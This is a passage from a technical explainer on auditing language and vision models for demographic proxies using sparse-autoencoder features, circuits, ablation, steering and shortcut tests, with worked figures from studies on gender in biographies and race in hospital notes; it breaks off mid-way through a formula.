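A feature in a late layer may depend on several earlier ones, and a circuit shows these connections. To build one, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs at many points in Pythia-70M and treated each feature strength and each SAE's error term as a separate node. The features and the error together reproduce the activation exactly, so the circuit describes the original model. The errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations, so without the error nodes the circuit would describe a slightly different model.

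The method estimates the indirect effect of each node and keeps the nodes whose effect is above a threshold. It then does the same for the connections between nodes, called edges. An edge's effect is the product of three numbers. Suppose an ablation lowers an early feature for the word "Medicaid" by 6, each unit of that feature adds 0.5 to a later feature for low income, and each unit of the later feature adds 0.04 to the score. The effect through this edge is −6 × 0.5 × 0.04 = −0.12. If an edge skips over intermediate nodes, the method subtracts the effect that passes through those nodes to avoid counting it twice.

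To check how much of the model's behaviour a circuit *C* explains, they set every node outside it to its average and calculated its faithfulness:

faithfulness = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing)]

Here *m*(nothing) is the output when every node is at its average. A value of 1 means the circuit accounts for all of the model's performance on the task.

Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance at choosing between singular and plural verbs, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. But this comparison makes the features look better than they are, because an error node counts as one node even though it is a whole list of numbers that can carry a lot of information. Performance dropped severely when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

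For one version of the task, they raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to label by hand, which left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. An auditor who finds no proxy in such a circuit has examined about a fifth of the behaviour.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

This kind of audit began with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks and colleagues introduced in the same paper. They used Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could label every training biography correctly by detecting profession, gender or a mixture of the two. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

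They froze Pythia-70M, averaged the activations of its second-to-last layer over each biography, and trained a linear probe to predict profession. They then computed a circuit of 67 features for the classifier's performance on its training data.

For each feature, the researchers looked at the passages of general text that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. They kept another that was active on "nurse" and "RN". They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero.

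| Accuracy on the balanced test set | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
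| Oracle (trained on balanced data) | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the output matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%. The last column is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

SHIFT's improvement came from female professors and male nurses, for whom accuracy in predicting profession rose from 24.5% to 84.5%. For male professors and female nurses, it fell from 99.3% to 92.5%. These figures can be calculated from the first two columns. An output for a male professor or female nurse is either right about both profession and gender or wrong about both, while an output for anyone else is right about exactly one. Adding the two accuracies and subtracting 50 points therefore gives the accuracy for male professors and female nurses.

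The retrained probe learned from the same one-sided training set, with the 55 features still set to zero. It could have gone back to predicting from gender if the activations still made that easy. Its gender accuracy was only 52.0%, so the ablation seems to have removed most of the gender information that such a probe would use.

Choosing features by reading them gave the same profession accuracy as choosing them with gender labels, and higher accuracy for the worst-performing group. Marks and colleagues also tried reading neurons, but abandoned that version because they could interpret almost none of them. The concept bottleneck was the only other method that needed no balanced data. It gave the probe only each biography's similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", so it required a list of the concepts that should count. SHIFT requires neither such a list nor examples of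 female professors or male nurses. That would help with, for instance, medical data in which nearly all the positive cases come from one hospital.

### How far the result carries over

Gender in biographies is close to an ideal case because many of the 67 features detected gendered pronouns or names, which a person can easily recognise. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with features from different parts of Pythia-70M. Ablating gender features only at the embedding, where the model looks up each token before processing its context, raised profession accuracy from 59% to 86%. Ablating them in five further layers as well raised it only to 88%, so most of the usable gender signal was in individual words.

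Hospital notes contain some explicit words of this kind, and Ahsan and Wallace also ablated race features in clinical tasks. But radiologists generally can't see race in a chest X-ray, so someone shown the image patches that activate a feature might be unable to tell whether it concerns race. A feature for asthma inhalers is easy to interpret but hard to judge, because inhaler use may be both a medical reason for a higher score and a clue to insurance status.

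Results from a small model may also not hold for a larger one. Using the same two professions, Karvonen and colleagues trained biased classifiers on Pythia-70M and on Gemma-2-2B, a model about 30 times larger. The Pythia classifier had a gender accuracy of 77% and a profession accuracy of 72%. The figures for Gemma were 64% and 86%, so gender was no longer the main signal. When trained with a large batch size, the Gemma classifier hardly used gender.

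Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, found the opposite balance for their own Gemma-2-2B classifier, with 79.5% for gender and 69.6% for profession. Two classifiers built on the same language model can rely on different things, so an auditor has to test the one in use.

### From an experiment to a benchmark

Karvonen and colleagues automated SHIFT so that they could use it to compare SAEs. Their probe reads the SAE's output directly, so they could score each feature without running the rest of the model:

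attribution = (*v*<sub>i</sub> · *w*) × (mean strength in positive cases − mean strength in negative cases)

Here *w* is the probe's list of weights. The first factor is how much each unit of the feature adds to the probe's score, and the second is how much more active the feature is in one class than in the other. A language model then judged whether each of the top features concerned gender or profession. It agreed moderately with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A faster version skips the judge and uses a probe trained on gender labels to choose the features.

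The benchmark score is the share of lost accuracy that the ablation recovers:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

For the original SHIFT experiment, this ratio is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. In the automated test, a single TopK SAE reached 90% profession accuracy, while 16 SAEs of the older design together reached 88%.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) later included the test in *SAEBench*, a standard suite that they applied to more than 200 SAEs. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes a recent use of the procedure, in which researchers set the chosen features to zero, add the original error term back so that nothing else changes, and don't retrain the probe.

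The score is a poor guide to which dictionary is better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from known features and compared them with a perfect dictionary containing those features. With ten features ablated, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 ablated, better dictionaries tended to get lower scores. On Gemma-2-2B, the ten-feature score fell during training for two of four SAEs.

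The score is also noisy. Chanin calculated that two ten-feature scores from single runs must differ by about 0.03 for the difference to be reliable. Gadgil and colleagues found a difference of about 0.02 between boosting and a single large SAE on a measure of this kind, which could easily be noise.

Chanin recommends against using this benchmark at all. The most reliable alternative in the audit measures how well a few features predict known labels across 113 datasets. The criticism applies to ranking dictionaries by their scores, so an auditor can still ablate a feature and measure the effect on a model's output.

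### Dictionaries for rare concepts

SHIFT can remove only what the dictionary contains. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) simulated an incomplete dictionary by keeping only 4,096 of the 32,768 features in each of Pythia-70M's SAEs. After ablation, accuracy was 80.5% for profession and still 68.2% for gender. Retraining the probe didn't help, because it could still use the gender information outside the dictionary.

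To fix this, they specialised the SAEs. Starting from five biographies, they used a search model to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from a general collection, then continued training the SAEs on that text. With the cut-down dictionary, accuracy rose to 89.6% for profession and fell to 52.2% for gender. With the full dictionary, profession accuracy rose from 88.5% to 90.2% and worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. The specialised features also accounted for some of the effect previously attributed to the error nodes.

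The improvement for the full dictionary may be overstated. Muhamed and colleagues used gender labels from balanced data to choose which features to ablate, trying up to 200 features and keeping the number that worked best. Their results for the ordinary dictionary are identical to those Marks and colleagues got by reading features to choose which to ablate, so the comparison may mix two ways of choosing features. After retraining, the ordinary and specialised dictionaries scored almost the same for the worst group, at 89.0% and 89.5%. The result for the incomplete dictionary is more useful for audits, because an auditor could use a small set of hospital notes to specialise a public dictionary that lacks clinical features.

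### A faster method on a larger model

Yin and colleagues tested SHIFT and their own method, CircuitLasso, on Gemma-2-9B, which is more than 100 times larger than Pythia-70M. CircuitLasso records the model's features on many inputs and fits a regression that predicts later features, or the output, from earlier ones, without intervening in the model. An L1 penalty sets most of the connections to zero.

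| Gemma-2-9B, balanced test set | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 70.8% | 78.2% | 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 94.7% | 50.0% | 91.5% |
| Linear probing on SAE features | 95.0% | 50.5% | 91.0% |
| SHIFT | 77.1% | 52.8% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 96.0% | 51.3% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 81.5% | 50.3% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 96.9% | 50.5% | 91.5% |
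| Oracle | 95.7% | 50.0% | 90.5% |

Without retraining, SHIFT did much worse here than on Pythia-70M. If the gender column means the same as before, accuracy for male professors and female nurses fell from 99% to about 80%, so the ablation must have removed information about profession as well as gender. Retraining made up for this, presumably because other features still carried enough information about profession.

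The concept bottleneck, which uses no SAE, reached 94.7% without any of this. On Pythia-70M it had been five points behind SHIFT. The bottleneck is simpler, and it now looks like the better choice for a developer who only wants a fairer profession classifier and can list the relevant concepts. SHIFT's advantage is that it shows which signals the original classifier used.

CircuitLasso's main benefit is speed. It took 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 for SHIFT, and left 59 features to read instead of 71. Neither time includes the reading. On artificial models with known circuits, it made about as many errors as the best method based on interventions, and most of its errors were missed connections.

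CircuitLasso has two drawbacks for an audit. First, its regression finds associations, which may not be causal. In GPT-2, it connected a feature for hunger to one for words ending in "-self", probably because sentences such as "He said that himself was hungry" were common in the data. Second, in the profession test, Yin and colleagues trained a new classifier on the SAE features and edited that. That classifier's weights show what it relies on, but an auditor usually needs to know about the model already in use. CircuitLasso is therefore best for listing candidate features, which the auditor then ablates in the original model.

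### Why an ablation can mislead

Ablating a feature may leave a prediction unchanged because another feature can substitute for it. Suppose a score rises by 0.18 when either or both of two Medicaid features are active. For a patient with both, ablating one changes nothing, but ablating both lowers the score by 0.18. Karvonen and colleagues point out in *SAEBench* that setting features to zero removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found all the features that represent it. They found that most designs became worse at removing gender and similar signals as the dictionary grew, and suspect that larger dictionaries split concepts across more features. Nested dictionaries were the exception on Gemma-2-2B. Both findings rest on the benchmark that Chanin criticises, but splitting is a known problem regardless.

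A later layer may also restore what the auditor removed from an earlier one, if the model can work out a patient's insurance from other words in the note. Auditors can account for this by ablating the feature at every token and removing candidate features in growing sets, such as the top 1, 5, 20 and 100, recording the gap each time. If the gap changes only after the auditor removes several features together, the model probably has substitutes for the feature.

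The opposite error is to mistake an effect of the ablation itself for evidence that the prediction depends on the feature. Suppose a feature for image texture has a strength between 6 and 10 in every X-ray. Setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they have never received, and the score may change only because that value is abnormal. The average can be abnormal too. If half the patients have a strength of 10 and half have zero, nobody has the average of 5. Steering carries the same risk, especially when it pushes a feature far above its usual maximum or below zero, since an SAE's strengths are never negative. Patching in a similar patient's value avoids the most extreme cases, but that value may still be unusual in combination with the first patient's other features.

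An ablation can also remove information the model legitimately needs. In the two-neuron example, ablating the Medicaid feature in a privately insured patient with diabetes and kidney disease would erase the information about both diseases. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar problem in images of faces. Its SAE's gender features were mixtures, closer to "human and male" and "human and female" than to "male" and "female". Removing them also removed information about hair, which the classifier needed. Subtracting one mixture from the other cancels the shared part and leaves a direction for gender alone. Checking accuracy within each group after an ablation can reveal whether it removed needed information.

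Finally, the proxy may be in the error term. The usual procedure keeps the error unchanged, so any information about race or insurance in it still reaches the output after the auditor ablates every relevant feature. The auditor can test this by treating the error as a node, leaving the features unchanged and swapping in the error term from a patient in the other group who has the same outcome. If that narrows the gap more than ablating all the candidate features does, the dictionary fails to capture much of the proxy, and the features' small effects are no evidence that the model's predictions don't depend on the attribute.

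## A complete audit: race in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace asked whether language models that read hospital notes use a patient's race when they shouldn't. They looked for race features in public dictionaries, steered the models with the strongest one, and then tried to reduce racial bias by ablating race features. They released the study in November 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

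### The notes, the models and the labels

The search used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database that, according to Soetan, covers more than 40,000 patients admitted to one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Ahsan and Wallace included adults who reported their race as White or Black. They left out other groups because those had too few patients.

Ahsan and Wallace studied the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they used a public SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the middle layer of the base model, the version before instruction tuning.

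Some features had misleading public descriptions. The "vehicle maintenance" feature was active on heart-valve replacements, and another, supposedly about stock management, was active on scheduling and discharge arrangements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore replaced the public descriptions with ones based on hospital notes. They tested each new description on passages where the feature was weakly, moderately and strongly active, plus an equal number where it was inactive. They later used the new descriptions to choose which features to ablate.

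### What the race feature responds to

In both models, the feature that best predicted race was one for mentions of African-American ethnicity. Its highest value in a note predicted whether the patient was Black with an AUC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model.

Only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race, but the feature could still depend more on those statements than on indirect clues, because doctors may state race mainly for Black patients. Suppose a tenth of the patients were Black and only their notes stated race. Then 43% of Black patients' notes would state it, and a feature that responded only to those statements would have an AUC of 0.43 + 0.57/2 = 0.715. If half the patients were Black, the same feature would have an AUC of only 0.54. Recalculating the AUC on notes that don't state race would show how much the indirect clues contribute, but Ahsan and Wallace don't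 report this.

The passages that activated the feature most strongly are better evidence that it responds to more than race words. Some were about conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy. Others were about cocaine use, prison, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It was active on mentions of Black patients, but also on mentions of a son in prison and a past jail term for armed robbery.

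The passages that activate the feature most strongly don't show how typical these responses are. An auditor would also want to know how often the word "cocaine" activates the feature, and whether it does so equally often in White patients' notes. If so, the feature reflects an association between cocaine and Black people that the model learned elsewhere, and provides little information about the patient in the note.

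The other features in each model's top five had much less obvious connections to race. In the 2B model, one was for dementia and other conditions of old age. It may have ranked highly because the two groups differed in age, which the search did not control for. In the 9B model, the others included features for family relationships and for patients described as "interactive".

### Steering towards a violent patient

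Because the feature was active on passages about violence, Ahsan and Wallace tested whether raising its strength would make the models label patients as violent. They took 500 summaries of hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same hospital. They prompted the model to name the patient's race, answer "yes" or "no" on whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and then explain the answer.

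| Effect of steering | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Black feature: change in share of "yes" answers | +0.51 | +0.80 |
| Black feature: share of outputs naming the patient as Black | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| White feature: change in share of "yes" answers | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| White feature: share of outputs naming the patient as White | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A rise of 0.80 means the 9B model went from rating at most a fifth of the patients as a risk to rating at least four-fifths of them as a risk. The feature can clearly change the model's answer, but it is less certain how much of that change is due to race.

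The feature also responds to prison, gunshot wounds and drugs, so raising it may signal to the later layers that the patient is Black, that the note involves violence, or both. The experiment changes everything the feature represents, although Ahsan and Wallace describe it as changing only race. An attribute swap on the same question, with "Black" or "White" written into the note, would have tested race alone.

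The size of the effect also depends on the steering strength. The researchers tried a range of strengths on 100 other notes and looked for a high share of "yes" answers relative to how unnatural the text became. This method favors strengths that produce a large effect, so 0.51 and 0.80 don't estimate how much a patient's race normally matters.

The White features are an imperfect control. In the middle layers, Ahsan and Wallace found no feature specific to White people, only features that were active on any use of the word "white", including "white blood cell". They therefore steered White features in layers 19 and 31 instead. Steering later leaves fewer layers in which a change of race can affect the model's answer. A random feature in the same middle layer would have been a useful second control.

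### Explanations that leave out race

Ahsan and Wallace searched both models' explanations for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. In one example, steering changed the stated race from "not mentioned" to African American and the answer from "no" to "yes". The explanation cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

They conclude that the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out, is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what produced the answer. But the prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so this text is a justification after the fact. A model that reasoned first might mention race more often, or the reasoning might change its answer. The result still matters for doctors, who may well see this kind of explanation. Someone who read only the explanation couldn't have told that steering a race feature had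 changed the answer.

### Ablation in invented patient stories

To test whether ablation could reduce bias, Ahsan and Wallace first asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition, including the patient's race. They chose conditions on which the Black feature was strongly active and generated 500 stories for each. They then compared ablating that feature with adding an instruction to the prompt to avoid stereotyped demographics.

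| Share of invented patients who were Black | Model | Original | Feature ablated | Anti-bias prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 52% | 71% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 73% | 84% |

Ablation lowered the share of Black patients by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with 18 for the prompt. The study treats a lower share as better, which is reasonable at these levels but not all the way down to zero. Gestational hypertension and fibroids are more common among Black women, so the target should be the actual share of Black patients among people with each condition.

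Part of the drop may also come from the procedure. Ahsan and Wallace ablated the feature and then rebuilt the activation from the dictionary. Rebuilding can change the stories by itself if it discards the error term, and they report no control in which they rebuilt the activation without ablating the feature.

### Ablation in tasks on patient notes

In the harder tests, the model had to make a decision about a particular patient. In three of them, it read a summary of a real hospital stay and judged whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, gestational hypertension or uterine fibroids. Ahsan and Wallace removed notes that would have made the answer obvious. In the cocaine test, for example, they kept notes on male patients that contained the word "cocaine" but not the phrase "cocaine abuse". They made two copies of each note and wrote "African-American" into one and the White equivalent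 into the other.

The remaining tests used Q-Pain, a set of medical scenarios in which the patient should receive pain medication. The paired scenarios differ in the patient's name as well as the stated race.

A logit is the number a model assigns to a word before converting it to a probability. The yes/no score is the model's logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no". The racial gap is the average score for the Black versions minus the average for the White versions.

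| Task | Model | Pairs | Racial gap before ablation | Change in yes/no score after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 437 | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 229 | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 223 | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 100 | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Pain medication | 9B | 100 | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant. If the model gave the White version of a note a 50% chance of "yes", a gap of 0.51 would mean a 62% chance for the Black version, and a gap of 0.15 would mean 54%. In the pain task, the 9B model was less likely to offer medication to Black patients, while the 2B model was more likely to.

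Ahsan and Wallace then used the new descriptions to pick out every feature related to race or ethnicity, seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model. Ablating them all changed the yes/no score by at most 2.9%. Ablating race features in five consecutive layers, starting from the middle layer, gave almost the same result.

### A small change in score can be a large change in the gap

The percentages in the last column measure how much ablation changes the score, not bias. The racial gap may be only a small part of that score. Suppose a model gives the White version of a note a score of 10 and the Black version 10.5. An ablation that lowered the Black version's score to 10 would remove the whole gap, but it would change that score by 4.8% and leave the White version's score unchanged, an average change of 2.4%.

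Ahsan and Wallace also report the gaps after ablation. The gap fell by 0.05 for fibroids (about 10% of the original gap) and by 0.03 for gestational hypertension (about 17%), and ablation had no effect in the other three tests. The race features therefore accounted for a small part of the bias, but more than "at most 2.9%" suggests.

Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better, significantly reducing the gap in four of the five tests. In the fifth, cocaine abuse, it overcorrected, and the model leaned towards "yes" for White patients.

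A smaller gap doesn't show that the answers became more accurate, and Ahsan and Wallace did not measure this. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) measured accuracy for similar prompts in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*. They had Llama 3.1 8B decide from discharge summaries whether patients had each of 16 diseases. They chose diseases for which gender should not matter, but changing a single gender word altered the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease.

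Telling the model to rely only on clinical findings corrected 12.9% of its errors but made 2.8% of its correct answers wrong. Because it had far more correct answers than errors, the net effect was 126 more mistakes. Asking it to be objective added 83. Both prompts concerned gender without mentioning it directly, so the results may not carry over to an instruction about race, but they are a good reason to check such an instruction's effect on accuracy before adopting it.

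### The proxies stayed in the notes

Inserting race words, like any attribute swap, leaves the other clues in the note unchanged. If a note mentions prison, both versions mention it, so any effect on the score cancels out in the comparison. The model's inferences from such clues may matter more in practice, since about 96% of the notes in the search never stated the patient's race. The names in Q-Pain are the only indirect clue that any of the swaps changed.

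The choice of features had the same limitation. Ahsan and Wallace ablated features whose descriptions mentioned race, ethnicity, nationality or language. Of the five features that best predicted race in each model, only the first had such a description. The features for dementia, family relationships and "interactive" patients stayed in place, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an auditor removed the features that indirectly predict race.

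The ablation does provide some evidence about one proxy, the word "cocaine". The Black feature responds to this word, which appeared in every note in the cocaine task. Ablating the feature would have removed its responses to both the word and stated race, but the score barely changed. The feature's association between cocaine and Black patients therefore seems to have had little influence on this decision, although the mean absolute change would be stronger evidence.

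To measure the indirect effect, an auditor could take the original notes of Black and White patients, exclude any notes that state race, and compare the two groups' scores among patients with the same outcome. The auditor would then ablate the features that predict race, whatever their descriptions, and measure how much the gap in scores shrinks.

### Is race spread across clinical concepts?

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be fairly localised when a model invents a patient, but dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts when it reasons about a real note. Removing race information would then remove medical information too. The auditor would also still have to decide whether each clinical feature was really "race information in disguise", which is the problem the dictionary was meant to solve.

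Part of the contrast has a simpler explanation. In the invented stories, the model writes the character's race itself, so ablating a feature that promotes the word "Black" will make that word less common. In the tasks on notes, the model reads the patient's race and answers "yes" or "no", and race may affect that answer by several routes. By the middle layer, the model may already have copied the information from "African-American" to other words in the note, where different features could represent it.

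Earlier work from the same group supports the idea that race is harder to localise than gender. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used patching on three open language models. Information about gender was concentrated in a few MLP layers, which process each word separately. Copying the activation for "male" into a prompt could change the gender of an invented patient and affected predictions such as the risk of depression. Information about race was more widely distributed, and patching could change the patient's race only to a degree.

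Patching copies the whole activation at the chosen place, including anything an SAE would miss, so a poor dictionary can't be the only reason that race is hard to control. In the first version of the study, which covered only OLMo-7B, Ahsan and colleagues found gender at layer 18 and race across the early and middle layers. Ahsan and Wallace ablated features only from the middle layer onwards, so the earlier layers could still pass on information about race.

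But information about race can be spread across layers without being entangled with clinical concepts. The paired notes can test for entanglement directly, because the two versions of each note differ only in race. The auditor could find the features whose strengths differ between the versions, copy the White version's strengths into the Black version and see whether the gap closes. If only clinical features close it, race is entangled with them. If no set of features does, the information about race is probably in the error term or reaches the answer through other layers.

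### Related results from 2026

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, compared stated race with indirect clues in three other models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used sentences from MIMIC-III in which annotators had marked both direct mentions, such as "AA female", and indirect ones, such as a patient's need for a Spanish interpreter. They trained separate probes for the two kinds and checked which words each probe's direction made more likely.

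For Black patients, the directions for stated race pointed to words such as "African" and "black", and those for indirect clues pointed to places such as Haiti and Nigeria. The neurons most closely aligned with the two kinds of direction overlapped only partly. An experiment that inserts race words can therefore miss some parts of the model that respond to proxies.

Hu and colleagues also asked each model to infer a patient's race from the indirect clues. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers then reversed and amplified neurons linked to each model's most common wrong answer. When they did this to the neurons for stated race, all three models stopped giving that answer, and about 80% of Llama's targeted errors became correct. Some errors remained when they used the neurons for indirect clues instead.

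The comparison favours the neurons for stated race, because the task was to name a race. Suppressing neurons that promote the word "Asian" will prevent that answer, whatever led the model to it. The samples for the other two models were also small, with 27 targeted errors for Qwen and 16 for Mistral. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis or treatment. Their work extends to new models the finding that race is distributed, but it doesn't replicate the SAE results because it used neurons.

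*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) used SAEs to study mortgage decisions and found no race features. The researchers gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved about 27% of each group. The researchers then averaged the difference in activations between the two versions and added this average, multiplied by up to 40, to the activations in the middle layers. At the highest strength, this turned almost all of 32 approvals for applicants with White-associated names into denials. Changing the activations in the opposite direction for applicants with Black-associated names had little effect.

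The model can respond to this direction when pushed this strongly, but the equal approval rates suggest that it normally doesn't. The study's control, which used differences between names from the same racial group, flipped far fewer decisions, but its push was also weaker because those differences were much smaller.

Tripathy and Buckmann searched public SAEs at four layers for features whose strength differed between the paired applications. None of the features they found was recognisably about race. They suggest that the information is spread over many features, or that a dictionary of 16,000 features is too small. They may also have missed a race feature because most of their analysis used activations at the last word of the prompt, and such a feature might be active only on the name. Whatever the reason, the contrast with the hospital notes fits the idea that these dictionaries capture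 explicit race words better than indirect signals.

Both results are also relevant to methods that edit a whole direction for race instead of individual features. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) uses such a method for hiring and admissions.

### One hospital and a borrowed dictionary

All the real notes, including those used for steering and the risk tasks, came from one Boston hospital. Doctors elsewhere may state race more or less often, use different abbreviations or record social history differently. A feature that is active on mentions of prison and cocaine in these notes might therefore predict race better or worse at another hospital.

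The check on gpt-oss-20b suggests that the troubling associations aren't unique to Gemma-2, but it consisted only of reading the strongest passages. The steering and ablation results all come from the two Gemma-2 models. Each of the three medical conditions was tested on only one of these models, so the larger gap for fibroids could be due to either the condition or the model.

The dictionary is a more basic limitation. Google trained the SAEs on base models processing general text, while the experiments ran instruction-tuned models on clinical notes. Both differences could leave more information about race in the error term, where the ablations could not remove it. Ahsan and Wallace did not test whether a probe could recover race from that error, or whether an SAE trained on clinical notes would do better. The weak ablation results may be due as much to this dictionary as to the models.

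### Using the feature as a warning

In Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, Ahsan hopes that an SAE could alert doctors when race is affecting a recommendation, so that they could correct for it or look for another solution, such as retraining the model. Ahsan also points out that an anti-bias prompt makes a fair answer more likely but can't guarantee one.

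The experiments don't yet support such an alert. An active race feature shows the model encodes something about race, but in the tasks on notes these features had almost no effect on the answer. The alert might also go off for a White patient whose note mentions cocaine, and miss cases where the model inferred race from clues the feature doesn't cover. To be useful, the alert would have to ablate the feature for that particular patient and report whether the recommendation changed.

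Developers can also act earlier, while fine-tuning a model for a clinical task. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) presents CAST, which uses SAE features to identify meaningless artefacts of how doctors write notes and suppresses them during this stage. CAST targets documentation habits and has not been tested on race.

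## Telling a demographic shortcut from shared biology

Ahsan and Wallace suspected that race was entangled with medical information in the hospital notes, so that removing one would damage the other. The same problem arises with age in eye photographs. *PAPILA* (Kovalyk, Morales-Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) reports that glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, affects about one in 200 people under 50 and one in ten over 80. If an auditor removes information about age from a model's activations and the model gets worse at detecting glaucoma, there are two possible explanations. The model may have been using age as a shortcut, treating old-looking eyes as diseased because most glaucoma patients in its training data were old. This would cause false alarms in healthy older people and missed cases in younger ones. Alternatively, the biology may overlap, with glaucoma changing the eye in some of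 the same ways as ageing, so that removing age also removes signs of the disease.

An overlap is plausible because glaucoma speeds up a loss of nerve cells that also happens in normal ageing. In *Longitudinal and Cross-Sectional Analyses of Age Effects on Retinal Nerve Fiber Layer*, Zhang, Francis and colleagues (2016) followed 92 people with healthy eyes and found that the nerve layers at the back of the eye thin by about 0.2% a year. But the effect of normal ageing is weak, with age explaining only 3% of the variation between people in the thickness of one layer and 11% in the other.

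### ShorT: retraining with more or less age information

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called ShorT. It trains many versions of a disease model that encode age to different degrees, then checks whether the versions that encode age more strongly are also less fair. Each version has a second output that predicts age. Training rewards accurate age predictions to strengthen the model's encoding of age, or penalises them to weaken it.

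Brown and colleagues trained 125 versions of a model that detects effusion, or fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. For each version, they measured how accurately a probe could read age from the activations and how much the model's sensitivity and false-positive rate changed with age. Versions from which the probe read age less accurately were slightly fairer (a correlation of −0.22 between the probe's error and unfairness). They then dropped selected patients from the training data until those with effusion were 11 years older on average than those without, and the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, the correlation was no longer significant. The test therefore responds to a shortcut they had created on purpose.

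They also found that a model for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, used race as a shortcut, and that some versions of it were fairer and no less accurate. An acne model performed unequally across ages, but they concluded that a shortcut was not the main cause because the correlation wasn't significant (−0.18, p = 0.07). That correlation is close to the −0.22 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds.

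ShorT doesn't measure how large a shortcut is, and a hospital that has bought a finished model can't retrain it 125 times. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that needs only two extra models, one trained on balanced data and one that predicts the attribute. It checks whether the audited model relies on the same image regions as the attribute predictor. This can suggest where in the image a shortcut lies, but the evidence is correlational.

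### The matched erasure test

Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, presents a test that leaves the model unchanged. A shortcut helps only if age predicts the disease in the data, while an overlap is in the images themselves. If the auditor selects patients so that age no longer predicts the disease, removing age should stop hurting accuracy in the first case and continue to hurt it in the second. The test has six steps:

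1. Run the images through the frozen model, train a logistic regression to predict the disease from the activations, and measure its AUC on held-out patients.
2. Subtract the average activation of patients under 60 from that of patients aged 60 and over, which gives a direction for age. Do the same with women and men for sex.
3. Remove both directions from every activation, retrain the classifier and measure the AUC again.
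4. Pair each diseased patient with a patient who doesn't have the disease, is of the same sex and is at most two years older or younger. Repeat the first three steps on these pairs alone.
5. Reassign age and sex at random among the paired patients, build new directions from the shuffled values and remove those instead. Do this 20 times and subtract the average cost.
6. Repeat the fourth and fifth steps with 20 different random pairings and average the results.

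The erasure cost is

*Δ* = AUC after erasure − AUC before erasure

and the excess cost is

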